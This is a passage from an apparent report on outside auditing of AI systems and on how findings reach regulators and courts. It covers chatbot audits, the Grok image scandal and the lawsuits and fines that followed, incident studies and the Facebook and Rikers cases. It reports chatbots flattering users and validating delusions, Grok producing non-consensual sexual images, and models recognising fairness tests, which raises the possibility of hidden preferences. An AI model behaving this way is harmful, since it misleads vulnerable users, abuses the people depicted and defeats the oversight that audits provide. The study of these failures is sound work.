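The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had measured them in 2017. Either company could have started out worse and improved just as fast as the named companies. Raji and Buolamwini also chose the two deliberately, Amazon because it was promoting its face recognition to police forces and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the original study. Kairos had therefore already been exposed to the publicity. A cleaner test would measure a larger group of companies,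 name a random half of them and then measure them all again.

The timing makes it unclear what the companies were reacting to. The researchers had sent them the results privately in December 2017, about two months before publishing the study, which named the companies. By the time of publication, IBM had updated results to show. It may have acted because of the private warning, the prospect of bad press or plans it already had. The reason matters to other auditors, who have to decide whether to warn a company before publishing and how long to wait.

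A company can also improve its score on a known test without improving its product as much. The researchers had not shared their set of portraits, but their paper described it well enough for others to build a similar one. IBM built one and reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker women, far below the 17 percent in the re-audit. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was more than 99 percent confident.

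### Auditing a chatbot

An auditor can mark a face classifier's short answers right or wrong, but has to interpret a chatbot's long conversations. In the summer of 2025, newspapers reported on people whose delusions had apparently grown worse as they talked with chatbots. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how far ChatGPT encouraged delusional thinking.

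They used 14 opening messages on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. Another AI model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns. The researchers tried each opening on two older models, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the public chat website and the application programming interface (API), which software developers use to send requests automatically. This made 56 conversations. Research assistants copied the messages to and from the website by hand, and two of them graded every reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as pointing the user to outside help.

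On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5. Through the API, ChatGPT-4o's rate was nearly twice as high as on the website, while ChatGPT-5's was somewhat lower. An auditor who used only the API, as most do because it is cheaper and faster, would have ranked the models correctly but exaggerated the difference between them. The two graders agreed only moderately on individual behaviours, with a correlation of 0.41, but the main results held with either grader.

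In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch on a larger scale. They sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot websites. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points lower on the websites, and on one test of flattery the gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 28.4 points. Adding copies of the companies' hidden instructions to the API requests did not close the accuracy gap. This difficulty did not arise in *Gender Shades* because the developer service was itself the product on sale.

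A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. On the websites that Wang and colleagues tested, about 5 percent of repeated answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. An auditor who changes a patient's race and sees a different answer therefore needs to know how often the answer would have changed anyway. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), audits of medical chatbots rarely make that comparison. The paper cites a study in which adding demographic details changed 20.3 percent of six models' answers to medical questions. If repeating the original questions changed nearly as many answers, the demographic details would explain very little of that figure. Kirgis and colleagues ran each opening only once per model and channel, so their results can't show how much a single conversation would differ if repeated.

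AI models can change without notice. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model two months apart and found that its behaviour had completely reversed under the same name. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the website and the API were running the same version even on the same day, since companies don't generally disclose this. A finding about a chatbot therefore applies to a particular date and to either the website or the API. If a company replies that the current version no longer behaves that way, outsiders can't rerun the old one to check the original finding. Auditors can at least keep full, dated transcripts and repeat their tests.

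Models may detect that they are being tested. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five recent models 40,726 requests to judge job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients who differed only in their names. In one part of the study, a model had to rank four applications side by side that were identical except for the names. Asked afterwards, without any hint, what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias in 89 percent of cases. They also ranked the four applicants equal every time, and they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby. Because the texts were otherwise the same and the instructions allowed ties, the equal ranks can't show whether the models were hiding a preference from the auditor.

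Disguising the test by also varying the quality of the four applications worked better, and only 2 percent of the models' unprompted answers then described the request as a fairness test. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference, with or without the disguise. To test their method, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps of known size to some results. The method reliably found the larger gaps but not ones as small as those in dispute, so the study does not prove that the models treat everyone alike. Being listed first helped an applicant about as much as any measured demographic difference, so an auditor who always listed the white applicant first could mistake that advantage for racial bias.

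### Stages of an audit that lack tools

Much of this work depends on software that researchers have to find or write. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 tools for AI audits, counting checklists and statements of principle as tools. They also interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including companies, universities, newsrooms and government agencies. The table sorts the tools by audit stage. The study's own summary table gives slightly higher counts for most stages.

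| Stage | What the tools help with | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Finding systems and harms to investigate | 43 |
| Standards | Deciding what to measure a system against | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Access that the system's operator provides | 12 |
| Data collection | Gathering evidence independently | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measuring and explaining behaviour | 116 |
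| Audit communication | Presenting results to a wider audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Campaigning for a response | 13 |

A count of tools is only a rough guide to what auditors lack, because one good program may be enough for a stage where 100 poor ones aren't. The 184 tools for standards include 75 statements of principle or similar documents, yet the practitioners complained that they didn't know what to audit for. Several also doubted that popular programs for explaining a model's decisions were valid. Some wanted help with matters other than fairness, such as privacy or whether a system works at all.

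The interviews also revealed a shortage that the table does not show. Ojewale and colleagues found no tools made for cleaning and managing audit data, although one government auditor said that working out what the data meant was 90 percent of the job. Journalists said they nearly always had to write their own scrapers, which kept breaking. The collection ended in September 2023, so it leaves out newer tools such as the program that Wang and colleagues released for questioning chatbots through their websites.

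Audit tools are scarcest for the end of an audit, when somebody has to act on the result. Both communication tools are for displaying data. Ojewale and colleagues found no public registry of audit reports and no platform where auditors, journalists and activists could exchange findings. One of the few advocacy tools is the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, where people fighting algorithmic cuts to public benefits share what they have learned.

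## Complaints, lawsuits and campaigns by advocacy groups

University researchers can show that an AI system does harm, but they seldom have the lawyers or the time to make anyone respond. Advocacy groups often do that work. They collect testimony from people the system has harmed, work out which law its maker may have broken, file the claim and keep campaigning after reporters have moved on to other stories.

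Advocacy groups that sue must choose carefully which law to rely on. In February 2026 Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, sued the companies behind the chatbot Grok over sexual images that Grok produced for its users. For pictures that undress real people, Offlimits relied on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because altering someone's photograph involves processing that person's data. A sexual image of an invented child may involve nobody's data, so for those images Offlimits relied on the ordinary Dutch law of wrongful acts, according to Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026).

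### Four forms of action

A complaint is a request for a regulator to investigate. Under the GDPR, anyone whose data a company has used may complain, and a non-profit may complain for them if they authorise it. The evidence only has to justify an inquiry, because the regulator can demand the rest from the company. But the regulator then sets the pace. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly.

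To sue in its own name, a group needs legal standing, the right to bring that claim. US federal courts generally require proof that the group or one of its members has suffered an injury. Fair housing groups said they had suffered one when they sued Facebook over housing advertisements. Dutch law is less strict and lets a foundation sue to protect other people's interests if its statutes cover those interests, it meets certain safeguards and it has first tried to reach an agreement. Because Offlimits asked for no damages, the court applied lighter conditions and did not require it to name its supporters or prove how many it had. A group that sues also needs evidence that can withstand the other side's challenges.

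A group can instead support someone else's lawsuit by paying for it or supplying lawyers and expert evidence. The group does not need standing, because the claimant has it. Fonds Slachtofferhulp, a Dutch fund for victims, supported the Grok case in this way, and the judgment names only Offlimits as claimant.

A public campaign tries to persuade the people who buy or run a system. Campaigners don't need legal standing, and their evidence only has to convince those people, but they can't force them to do anything. In early 2020, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) was considering face recognition for its security cameras. The US group Fight for the Future ran more than 400 photographs of UCLA athletes and academics through Amazon's face recognition software, which wrongly matched 58 of them to mugshots. UCLA dropped the idea that February, although no court or regulator had ruled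 on it. Students had also opposed the plan, so the test probably wasn't the only reason. The test also didn't measure the system UCLA would have used, because the university had not chosen one.

### Counting Grok's images

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns the social media platform X. Users could reply to a stranger's photograph on X and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* in The New York Times (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

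The European non-profit AI Forensics published the first large count on 5 January. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 of Grok's images without filtering for content and used a Google AI model to identify what each one showed. People in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis, appeared in 53 percent. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand, which is enough to confirm a share of about half to within 10 percentage points. The model also classified 2 percent of the images, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Most of these were not sexual, but Bouchaud reviewed them by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire.

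Two days later Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a count by Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher who had followed Grok's account for 24 hours. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, and The New York Times both published estimates of the total on 22 January.

| Who counted | Images examined | Period | What they counted | Result |
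|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Genevieve Oh | One day's posts | Early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000, chosen at random | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3 million over 11 days |

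CCDH's estimate is a simple extrapolation. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the number of sexualised images in the sample as 12,995, and 101 of the sampled images appeared to show sexualised children. Grok had posted about 4.62 million images in all, so:

- All sexualised images: 12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million
- Those that appeared to show children: 101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

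With a random sample of this size, chance could shift the first figure by only about 31,000 either way. The second is less certain and could be from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of "sexualised" affects the estimate far more than chance does. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and according to Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* it did not assess whether the people shown had consented. Later accounts dropped these qualifications. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in an incident database, calls all 3 million images non-consensual. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, which presents an estimate as a minimum and uses a legal category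 where CCDH had given a description.

Other outsiders got very different numbers because they asked narrower questions. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites the detection company Copyleaks, which found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December, whereas CCDH's figure works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute. Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* started from 1,625 requests for abusive images, so it could describe the abuse but not estimate how common it was.

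### What the counts changed

French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, after two members of parliament raised the matter and before anyone had published a large count. The British regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, according to Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026). AI Forensics published the same day, but Ofcom attributed its formal investigation a week later to "widespread reports". Ofcom had issued no notice of a breach when it answered an information request in February, according to its *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act* (2026).

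American officials cited the counts publicly. Engadget's *California is investigating Grok over AI-generated CSAM and nonconsensual deepfakes* reports that California's attorney general cited an analysis of 20,000 images when he announced an investigation on 14 January. He cited it again two days later in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). He did not say who had done the analysis, but the figures match Bouchaud's. The following week 35 attorneys general demanded further action from xAI, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) gives Oh's hourly rate. These officials already knew about the problem from the news, but they learned its scale from the counts.

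By 9 January, X had limited image generation on the platform to paying users. On 14 January it said it had stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing. Both steps came before 22 January, so the two largest estimates can't have prompted them. AI Forensics kept measuring, and its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing minimal attire had fallen below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. The group also found much more explicit material on Grok's separate website and passed it to French regulators.

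The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January, and it was still open in early December 2026. The Commission's summary, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), mentions no outside count. The Act requires X to assess the risks of its own service every year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports so far had assessed Grok. The Commission has relied more visibly on outside evidence in its case against Meta. According to Sarah K's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), written for CCDH, the Commission's preliminary view was that Meta had not properly considered external evidence about how many children under 13 use Facebook and Instagram.

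In the Offlimits case, the Amsterdam court listed CCDH's estimate among the facts but based its decision on other evidence. The estimate covered images from before X tightened its rules, so it could not show whether the new rules worked. On 6 March, lawyers for xAI and X wrote that they "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still allowed such images. Three days later, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing. The judge also noted that the companies said some of these images were impossible to make, yet argued that nobody could guarantee full compliance.

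The court found reasonable grounds to doubt the safeguards and on 26 March banned Grok from making or distributing such images in the Netherlands. Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it violates the ban, up to €10 million, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026). A single new test of the current product therefore helped the claim more than an estimate of 3 million images did.

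The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) describes a gap in existing EU law. The Digital Services Act covered Grok's images because X distributed them, but would not have covered the same images in a private chatbot conversation. The AI Act required companies to label synthetic images but did not ban systems that make sexual ones. On 11 March the Commission confirmed this in a letter to a member of the European Parliament. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* attributes the ban's political momentum to that admission, and reports that France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block a wider package of AI rules unless it included a ban.

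Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the ban applied from 2 December. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* says the ban followed the Grok scandal. The outside counts helped show the scale of that scandal, but there is no direct evidence that they led to the ban. In March, Parliament's committees justified the ban by citing the harm to victims and the spread of "nudification" apps, but gave no figures (European Parliament, 2026).

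The ban also covers fewer kinds of images than the counts included. It applies to realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or sexually explicit activities without that person's explicit consent, and to child sexual abuse material (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Many of the bikini pictures in CCDH's count of 3 million would probably fall outside it. AI Forensics had argued in January that laws confined to sexually explicit images miss much of the harm. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

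### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American face recognition company, copied billions of photographs from the web and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Reporters exposed the business in January 2020. In May 2021, four groups (Privacy International, noyb, the Hermes Center and Homo Digitalis) complained to data protection regulators in five countries that Clearview had no lawful basis for using people's faces. In Greece, Homo Digitalis acted for a woman who had asked Clearview what data it held on her.

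| Country | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Austria | May 2023 | None, though the regulator found Clearview's conduct unlawful |

The Dutch regulator, to which the four groups had not complained, added a €30.5 million fine in 2024. The groups' complaints were only part of the reason for the other decisions, since the British inquiry had already begun in 2020 and individuals had also complained in France and Italy.

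By late 2025 Clearview was not known to have paid any of these fines. It appealed in Britain, where a tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because it thought the regulator lacked jurisdiction. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back. According to noyb, Clearview ignored the decisions in the EU, where it has no office and regulators have little to seize. Also that October, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, because managers can be held personally liable under criminal law. The Dutch court's penalties over Grok should be easier to collect, since X runs its European service through a company in Dublin.

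### The objection that advocates are partisan

Advocacy groups choose their cases, and critics suspect them of choosing those that suit their cause or their funders. Musk said that Grok's critics wanted an "excuse for censorship", according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. The ECR Group, a conservative bloc in the European Parliament, supports a parliamentary inquiry into the funding of non-governmental organisations. OpenAI has subpoenaed advocacy groups for information about their funders.

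Funding affects what advocacy groups study, though it doesn't always steer them against companies. Disha Verma, who works on technology policy in India, told CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, that funders readily pay for work with AI providers or on safety rules but lose interest when a researcher asks whether the police or welfare offices need AI at all.

The usual reply is that other people can test evidence whatever the motive of those who gathered it. Bouchaud's report names the funders of AI Forensics, including the Open Society Foundations, and describes how the images were classified. CCDH's definition includes swimwear, so readers who would exclude it can tell that the 65 percent figure is too high for their purposes. The New York Times used a different method and asked a narrower question, and still found at least 1.8 million sexualised images. In Amsterdam the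 companies' lawyers asked for the prompts and account details behind Offlimits' tests, and could challenge the results at a hearing. They did not dispute that Grok had made the video without checking for consent.

This works less well when the evidence has to stay private. AI Forensics withheld the worst images to avoid further harm, so readers can check its method but can't re-examine those images. Studies can also be hard to repeat. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. A hearing tests evidence properly only if the defendant takes part, which Clearview mostly declined to do in the EU.

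Neither check accounts for the cases that nobody brings. In a CIVICUS survey, only 17 percent of responding organisations said they tried to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated, and nearly half did no such work. Forty-five percent named secrecy about when and how organisations use AI systems as an obstacle. One respondent in Nigeria said the country lacked local experts who could audit companies' systems for bias, and that without them advocates could not credibly challenge powerful users of face recognition.

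## How findings fail to reach regulators and courts

Offlimits took its evidence about Grok to a judge, who acted on it within weeks. Most outside findings have no one to take them to court. Fragmentation is the lack of dependable links between outsiders' findings and formal governance, and among outsiders themselves. It takes three forms, and fixing one may not help with the others.

An outsider may have nowhere to send a finding. Data protection regulators in Europe take complaints about personal data, but a reporter who finds that a city's software ranks people badly may not know of any office that handles such reports. The reporter can only publish the finding and hope the right official reads it.

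An authority or company with no duty to respond to a finding may ignore it. Xiao and colleagues cite a New York City law that requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software but not to correct any discrimination the audits reveal. Lobbying may also make authorities less willing to act. Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026) describes a study of "corporate capture", in which public bodies come to serve companies' interests. The researchers found 249 instances in 100 articles about four AI policy events, and the most common kinds included the argument that regulation stifles innovation. The articles were about lawmaking and summits, so they can't show how often authorities drop a particular finding because of lobbying.

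Outsiders often don't coordinate or build on one another's results. The groups that counted harmful images made by Grok each defined "harmful" differently, so an official who wanted a single figure had to choose among their counts.

### Five steps from harm to remedy

Remedying a harm usually takes five steps: an outsider finds it, the outsider publishes the finding, a body with power notices, that body investigates, and somebody provides a remedy. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 60 percent chance of success once the previous one has succeeded. The chance of completing all five is then 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078, or about 8 percent. The table applies the same invented figure to 1,000 harms.

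| Step | What might stop it | Harms remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Found | The system is secret | 600 |
| Published | The company threatens to sue | 360 |
| Noticed by a body with power | There is no channel | 216 |
| Investigated | There is no duty to respond | 130 |
| Remedied | No law applies, or the company is out of reach | 78 |

Even if outsiders found and published all 1,000 harms, the other three steps would leave only 216 remedied. Raising any one step from 60 to 90 percent increases the share of harms remedied by half, from about 13 to 19 percent, so it makes sense to start with whichever step is cheapest to improve.

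Poor coordination can reduce a finding's chances at several steps. For example, two small tests that are unconvincing separately might persuade a regulator if the researchers used the same method and combined their results. Real cases skip steps or take them in a different order, as when a regulator discovers a harm itself.

### What happened after 1,060 incidents

Xiao and colleagues studied what followed 1,060 incidents recorded before December 2024 in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection that volunteers maintain. Three researchers read the summaries and recorded who took what action. They found 671 incidents in which somebody had done more than make a statement, and defined ten types of action from a random sample of 200 of these. Another 20 incidents produced no new types.

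An AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, then classified the full collection. The researchers compared its labels with human labels for 200 incidents. The model matched the human labels 87 percent of the time on which actions had occurred and 79 percent of the time on who had taken them. The human coders had agreed with one another 93 percent of the time on the first question and 90 percent on the second.

| What happened | Incidents | Share of 1,060 |
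|---|---|---|
| The party responsible made a public statement | 541 | 51% |
| Somebody investigated | 357 | 34% |
| Somebody began legal action | 176 | 17% |
| The party responsible faced a penalty, such as a fine | 114 | 11% |
| A government or company changed a law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Victims received compensation | 65 | 6% |
| A company discontinued a product or feature | 47 | 4% |

Public bodies investigated 220 of the incidents, media organisations 77 and AI companies 72, with some overlap. Only 15 percent of all incidents led to what Xiao and colleagues call a remedy, here meaning a penalty or compensation. So at most about 45 percent of the investigated incidents had a remedy, and fewer if some remedies came without an investigation. Reform, a separate category covering redesigns, recalls and new rules, appeared in 28 percent of incidents. Companies made nearly all the redesigns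 themselves, without needing outside approval.

In 304 incidents, or 29 percent, more than one kind of actor took the same type of action. This share is a poor measure of whether one group passed its findings to another, although Xiao and colleagues treat its low value as a sign of fragmentation. An incident in which a newspaper investigates and a regulator then issues a fine may not count, because the two actions are of different types, while one in which both investigate without any contact does. The figure also depends on the labels for who acted, which were the less accurate ones.

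The repository draws mainly on news reports, so a journalist had often made an incident public before a regulator opened a case. The study counts a media investigation only when the record describes one, which understates the media's part in discovering harms. The counts of 220 and 77 therefore do not show that regulators discover more harms than reporters do. The repository also omits harms that nobody reported, so the study cannot show how many harms fail at the first two steps.

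The 15 percent figure could be wrong in either direction. Prominent cases are more likely both to enter the repository and to attract a regulator, which would make the share of remedies too high. Private settlements and undecided lawsuits would make it too low. Some incidents may also have broken no law, in which case the lack of a penalty doesn't show that a finding failed to reach the right office. The study is good evidence that remedies are rare among publicised incidents, but weaker evidence that they are rare because findings don't reach regulators or courts.

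### When companies respond

The editors of another public collection, the AI Incident Database, hoped that companies would explain their own failures publicly, a practice borrowed from cybersecurity. Since 2023, the editors have tagged reports that contain an official response from whoever built or used the system. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed all 962 incidents in the database and their 4,743 reports, and found that only 48 incidents had a report tagged as a response.

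Most of the tags were wrong, as only five of the 163 tagged reports were official statements that a company had volunteered. Others recorded the reactions of victims or legislators, or quoted companies' replies to questions from journalists or regulators. One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. None of the five explained what the company would do differently.

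Incidents were more likely to have a tagged response when the system's builder and user were both unknown. The shares that Richards and colleagues report work out to about 15 percent of these incidents, compared with about 4 percent of those in which one organisation both built and ran the system. Deepfakes made up 80 percent of the incidents with an unknown builder and user. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, the database collected 21 "responses" from parents, the school, police, lawmakers and others. These were demands for action and attempts to help, and none came from the maker of the software. The timing of the tags may also explain some of the difference, since editors started adding them just as deepfakes were becoming common.

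The few substantial responses suggest that legal pressure helps. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents that drew a response and in which a system run by its own developer had harmed users. In three, officials had held the company to account, in some cases under existing trade or data law. In the other four, the responses were mostly slight, such as a statement or the temporary removal of a feature. Seven incidents are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is consistent with companies responding mainly when they have to.

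### What companies tell investors

American companies listed on a stock exchange must tell investors about "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether AI harms appear in these disclosures. They gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare a filing from before the incident with one from after it.

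An AI model sorted both incidents and passages in filings into 24 types of risk. Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. An incident counted as disclosed if the company had mentioned that type of risk, even if it never mentioned the incident.

| | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Risk type not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 | 99 |
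| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 | 950 |

Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident. When companies had not disclosed the risk beforehand, they did so afterwards in only 9 percent of cases. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves, or less than 2 percent.

The omissions depended heavily on who bore the harm. Filings covered 67 percent of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for instance, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search results cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed the type of risk involved in the first case but not the second.

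Disclosure has grown quickly. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in company disclosures fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But most of the added text is general, and a company counts as disclosing a risk even if it only warns that its AI might make mistakes. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. AI companies mostly describe possible harms instead of reporting past ones, as the mine operators had to.

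The results of the study by Allmendinger and colleagues are consistent with companies disclosing harms that might cost them money and leaving out those that wouldn't. The researchers could not observe these costs, however, so some companies may have omitted risks that did matter to investors. The study also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, and thousands of incidents involving no company registered with the US securities regulator. Within those limits, it shows that a duty to disclose to investors does little for outside findings. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could change this by fining companies for harms to the public, because investors would care about the risk of fines.

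### Housing advertisements on Facebook

In October 2016, ProPublica's reporters bought a Facebook advertisement aimed at house hunters and excluded people whom Facebook had linked to Black, Asian American or Hispanic interests. Facebook approved it, although the Fair Housing Act forbids housing advertisements that discriminate by race. A year later the reporters bought dozens of rental advertisements with similar exclusions, and Facebook approved those too. This finding eventually led to a binding remedy.

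| Date | Event | Years since the first report |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | ProPublica publishes its first test | 0 |
| March 2018 | Fair housing groups sue Facebook | 1.4 |
| August 2018 | The US housing department, HUD, files its own complaint | 1.8 |
| March 2019 | Facebook settles with civil rights groups, and HUD charges it with discrimination | 2.4 |
| April 2019 | University researchers publish tests of who sees the advertisements | 2.4 |
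| June 2022 | The Justice Department sues, and a court approves a settlement | 5.7 |
| January 2023 | The department and Meta agree targets for a new system | 6.2 |

The 2019 civil rights settlement restricted the choices that Facebook offered to housing advertisers. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook Settles Lawsuit Stemming from HUD Discrimination Complaint* lists categories that advertisers had been able to exclude, including "foreigners", "Puerto Rico Islanders" and people interested in "Hispanic Culture". University researchers gave several housing advertisements the same targeting and found that Facebook's own software still showed them to audiences of different racial make-up, a problem that restricting advertisers' choices could not fix.

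HUD objected to the delivery software in its charge a few days before the researchers published their study, so the study can't have prompted the objection. Facebook chose to have the charge heard in federal court, so HUD had to refer it to the Justice Department. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Files Lawsuit Against Meta and Outlines Proposed Settlement Structure* (2022) calls the resulting lawsuit "a direct outgrowth" of HUD's charge. The longest delay in the case, more than three years, was between the charge and the settlement.

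The U.S. Department of Justice set out the terms in *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had to stop using a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing audience. It also had to build a system that reduced racial and other gaps between the people an advertiser targeted and the people who saw the advertisement. If the department had judged the new system inadequate, the agreement would have ended and the lawsuit would have continued. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed but a trivial sum for a company of its size.

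The settlement also required the two sides to choose an independent reviewer to check Meta's compliance over time. Meta had to give the reviewer any information it needed to do this, and the court would settle disputes. The consultancy Guidehouse served as reviewer and delivered five reports between June 2023 and October 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the case.

It is unclear how much of this ProPublica caused. In its announcement, the department credits HUD's investigation and mentions no outside finding, though HUD acted on the same practice the reporters had exposed. The case had advantages that most AI findings lack: an old law clearly covered the conduct, both private groups and the government could enforce that law, and several organisations had the lawyers and patience to continue for years.

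### The jail algorithm at Rikers Island

New York City's jails on Rikers Island used an algorithm called the Housing Unit Balancer, or HUB. It predicted how likely each detainee was to be violent, then distributed detainees across housing units to reduce the risk of conflict. The consultancy McKinsey developed it as part of a project that cost the city $27.5 million.

The city and McKinsey claimed that violence had fallen by more than half in the units testing the new approach. ProPublica's *New York City Paid McKinsey Millions to Stem Jail Violence*, published in December 2019, drew on 36 interviews and more than 10,000 pages of records to show that this figure was unreliable. When the HUB selected detainees whom staff considered troublesome, staff replaced them with others they expected to behave. Errors in McKinsey's spreadsheets had also inflated the baseline level of violence by 10 to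 15 percent. Across the jails as a whole, violence had risen by nearly 50 percent since the firm began work. McKinsey denied that its consultants had improperly skewed the results, but the former jails commissioner had testified that officials chose the detainees "very carefully".

The city responded that it stood by the results and planned to use the HUB in the jails that would replace Rikers. Xiao and colleagues cite the case as one in which a system remained in use despite an exposé, though it lasted only about two and a half years after the exposé. *Matching prisoners to jails* (2022) quotes a May 2022 article by Reuven Blau in The City, a local news site, reporting that the jails commissioner was scrapping McKinsey's system for classifying detainees. The description fits the HUB, though the quoted passage doesn't name it.

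The commissioner's decision was part of an overhaul of the jails under a civil rights lawsuit filed in 2011, three years before McKinsey arrived. The court-appointed monitor submitted the overhaul plan in the *DOC Action Plan* (Office of the Monitor, 2022), and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York made it binding in its *Order* (2022). The monitor's letter concentrates on stabbings, absent staff and broken cell doors. A body with power was therefore already watching the jails when ProPublica published, but its task was to reduce violence and misconduct, and it had no particular reason to take up a report about an algorithm.

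ProPublica identified no law that the HUB had broken, whereas the Facebook advertisements fell under a specific prohibition. That probably explains much of the difference between the two cases, though the defendants and the parties willing to sue also differed. It is also unclear whether ending the HUB was a remedy, since one jail official told Blau that the department was going back to a system it had previously abandoned because it didn't work.

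### The case for loose links

Outsiders' loose ties to authorities have some advantages. An outsider who depends on an authority's cooperation may start to share its priorities or accept its demands for secrecy. If ProPublica had needed to send its evidence about Rikers through city hall, that evidence would have gone to people who had publicly promoted the results there.

Outsiders can also work faster alone. AI Forensics published its count of Grok's images five days after Musk posted his bikini picture, and agreeing on a common definition with other groups would have taken time. The separate counts that followed served as a check on one another. On Facebook, the reporters tested what advertisers could choose, and the university researchers tested what Facebook's software did with those choices. A single coordinated project might have tested only one of these.

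These are good reasons not to put outsiders under central direction, but a lack of coordination also has drawbacks. Several groups counted Grok's images within a month, while many less prominent systems went unexamined. Outsiders could reduce duplication by sharing data and lists of planned work, while keeping control of their own investigations and leaving room for disagreement.

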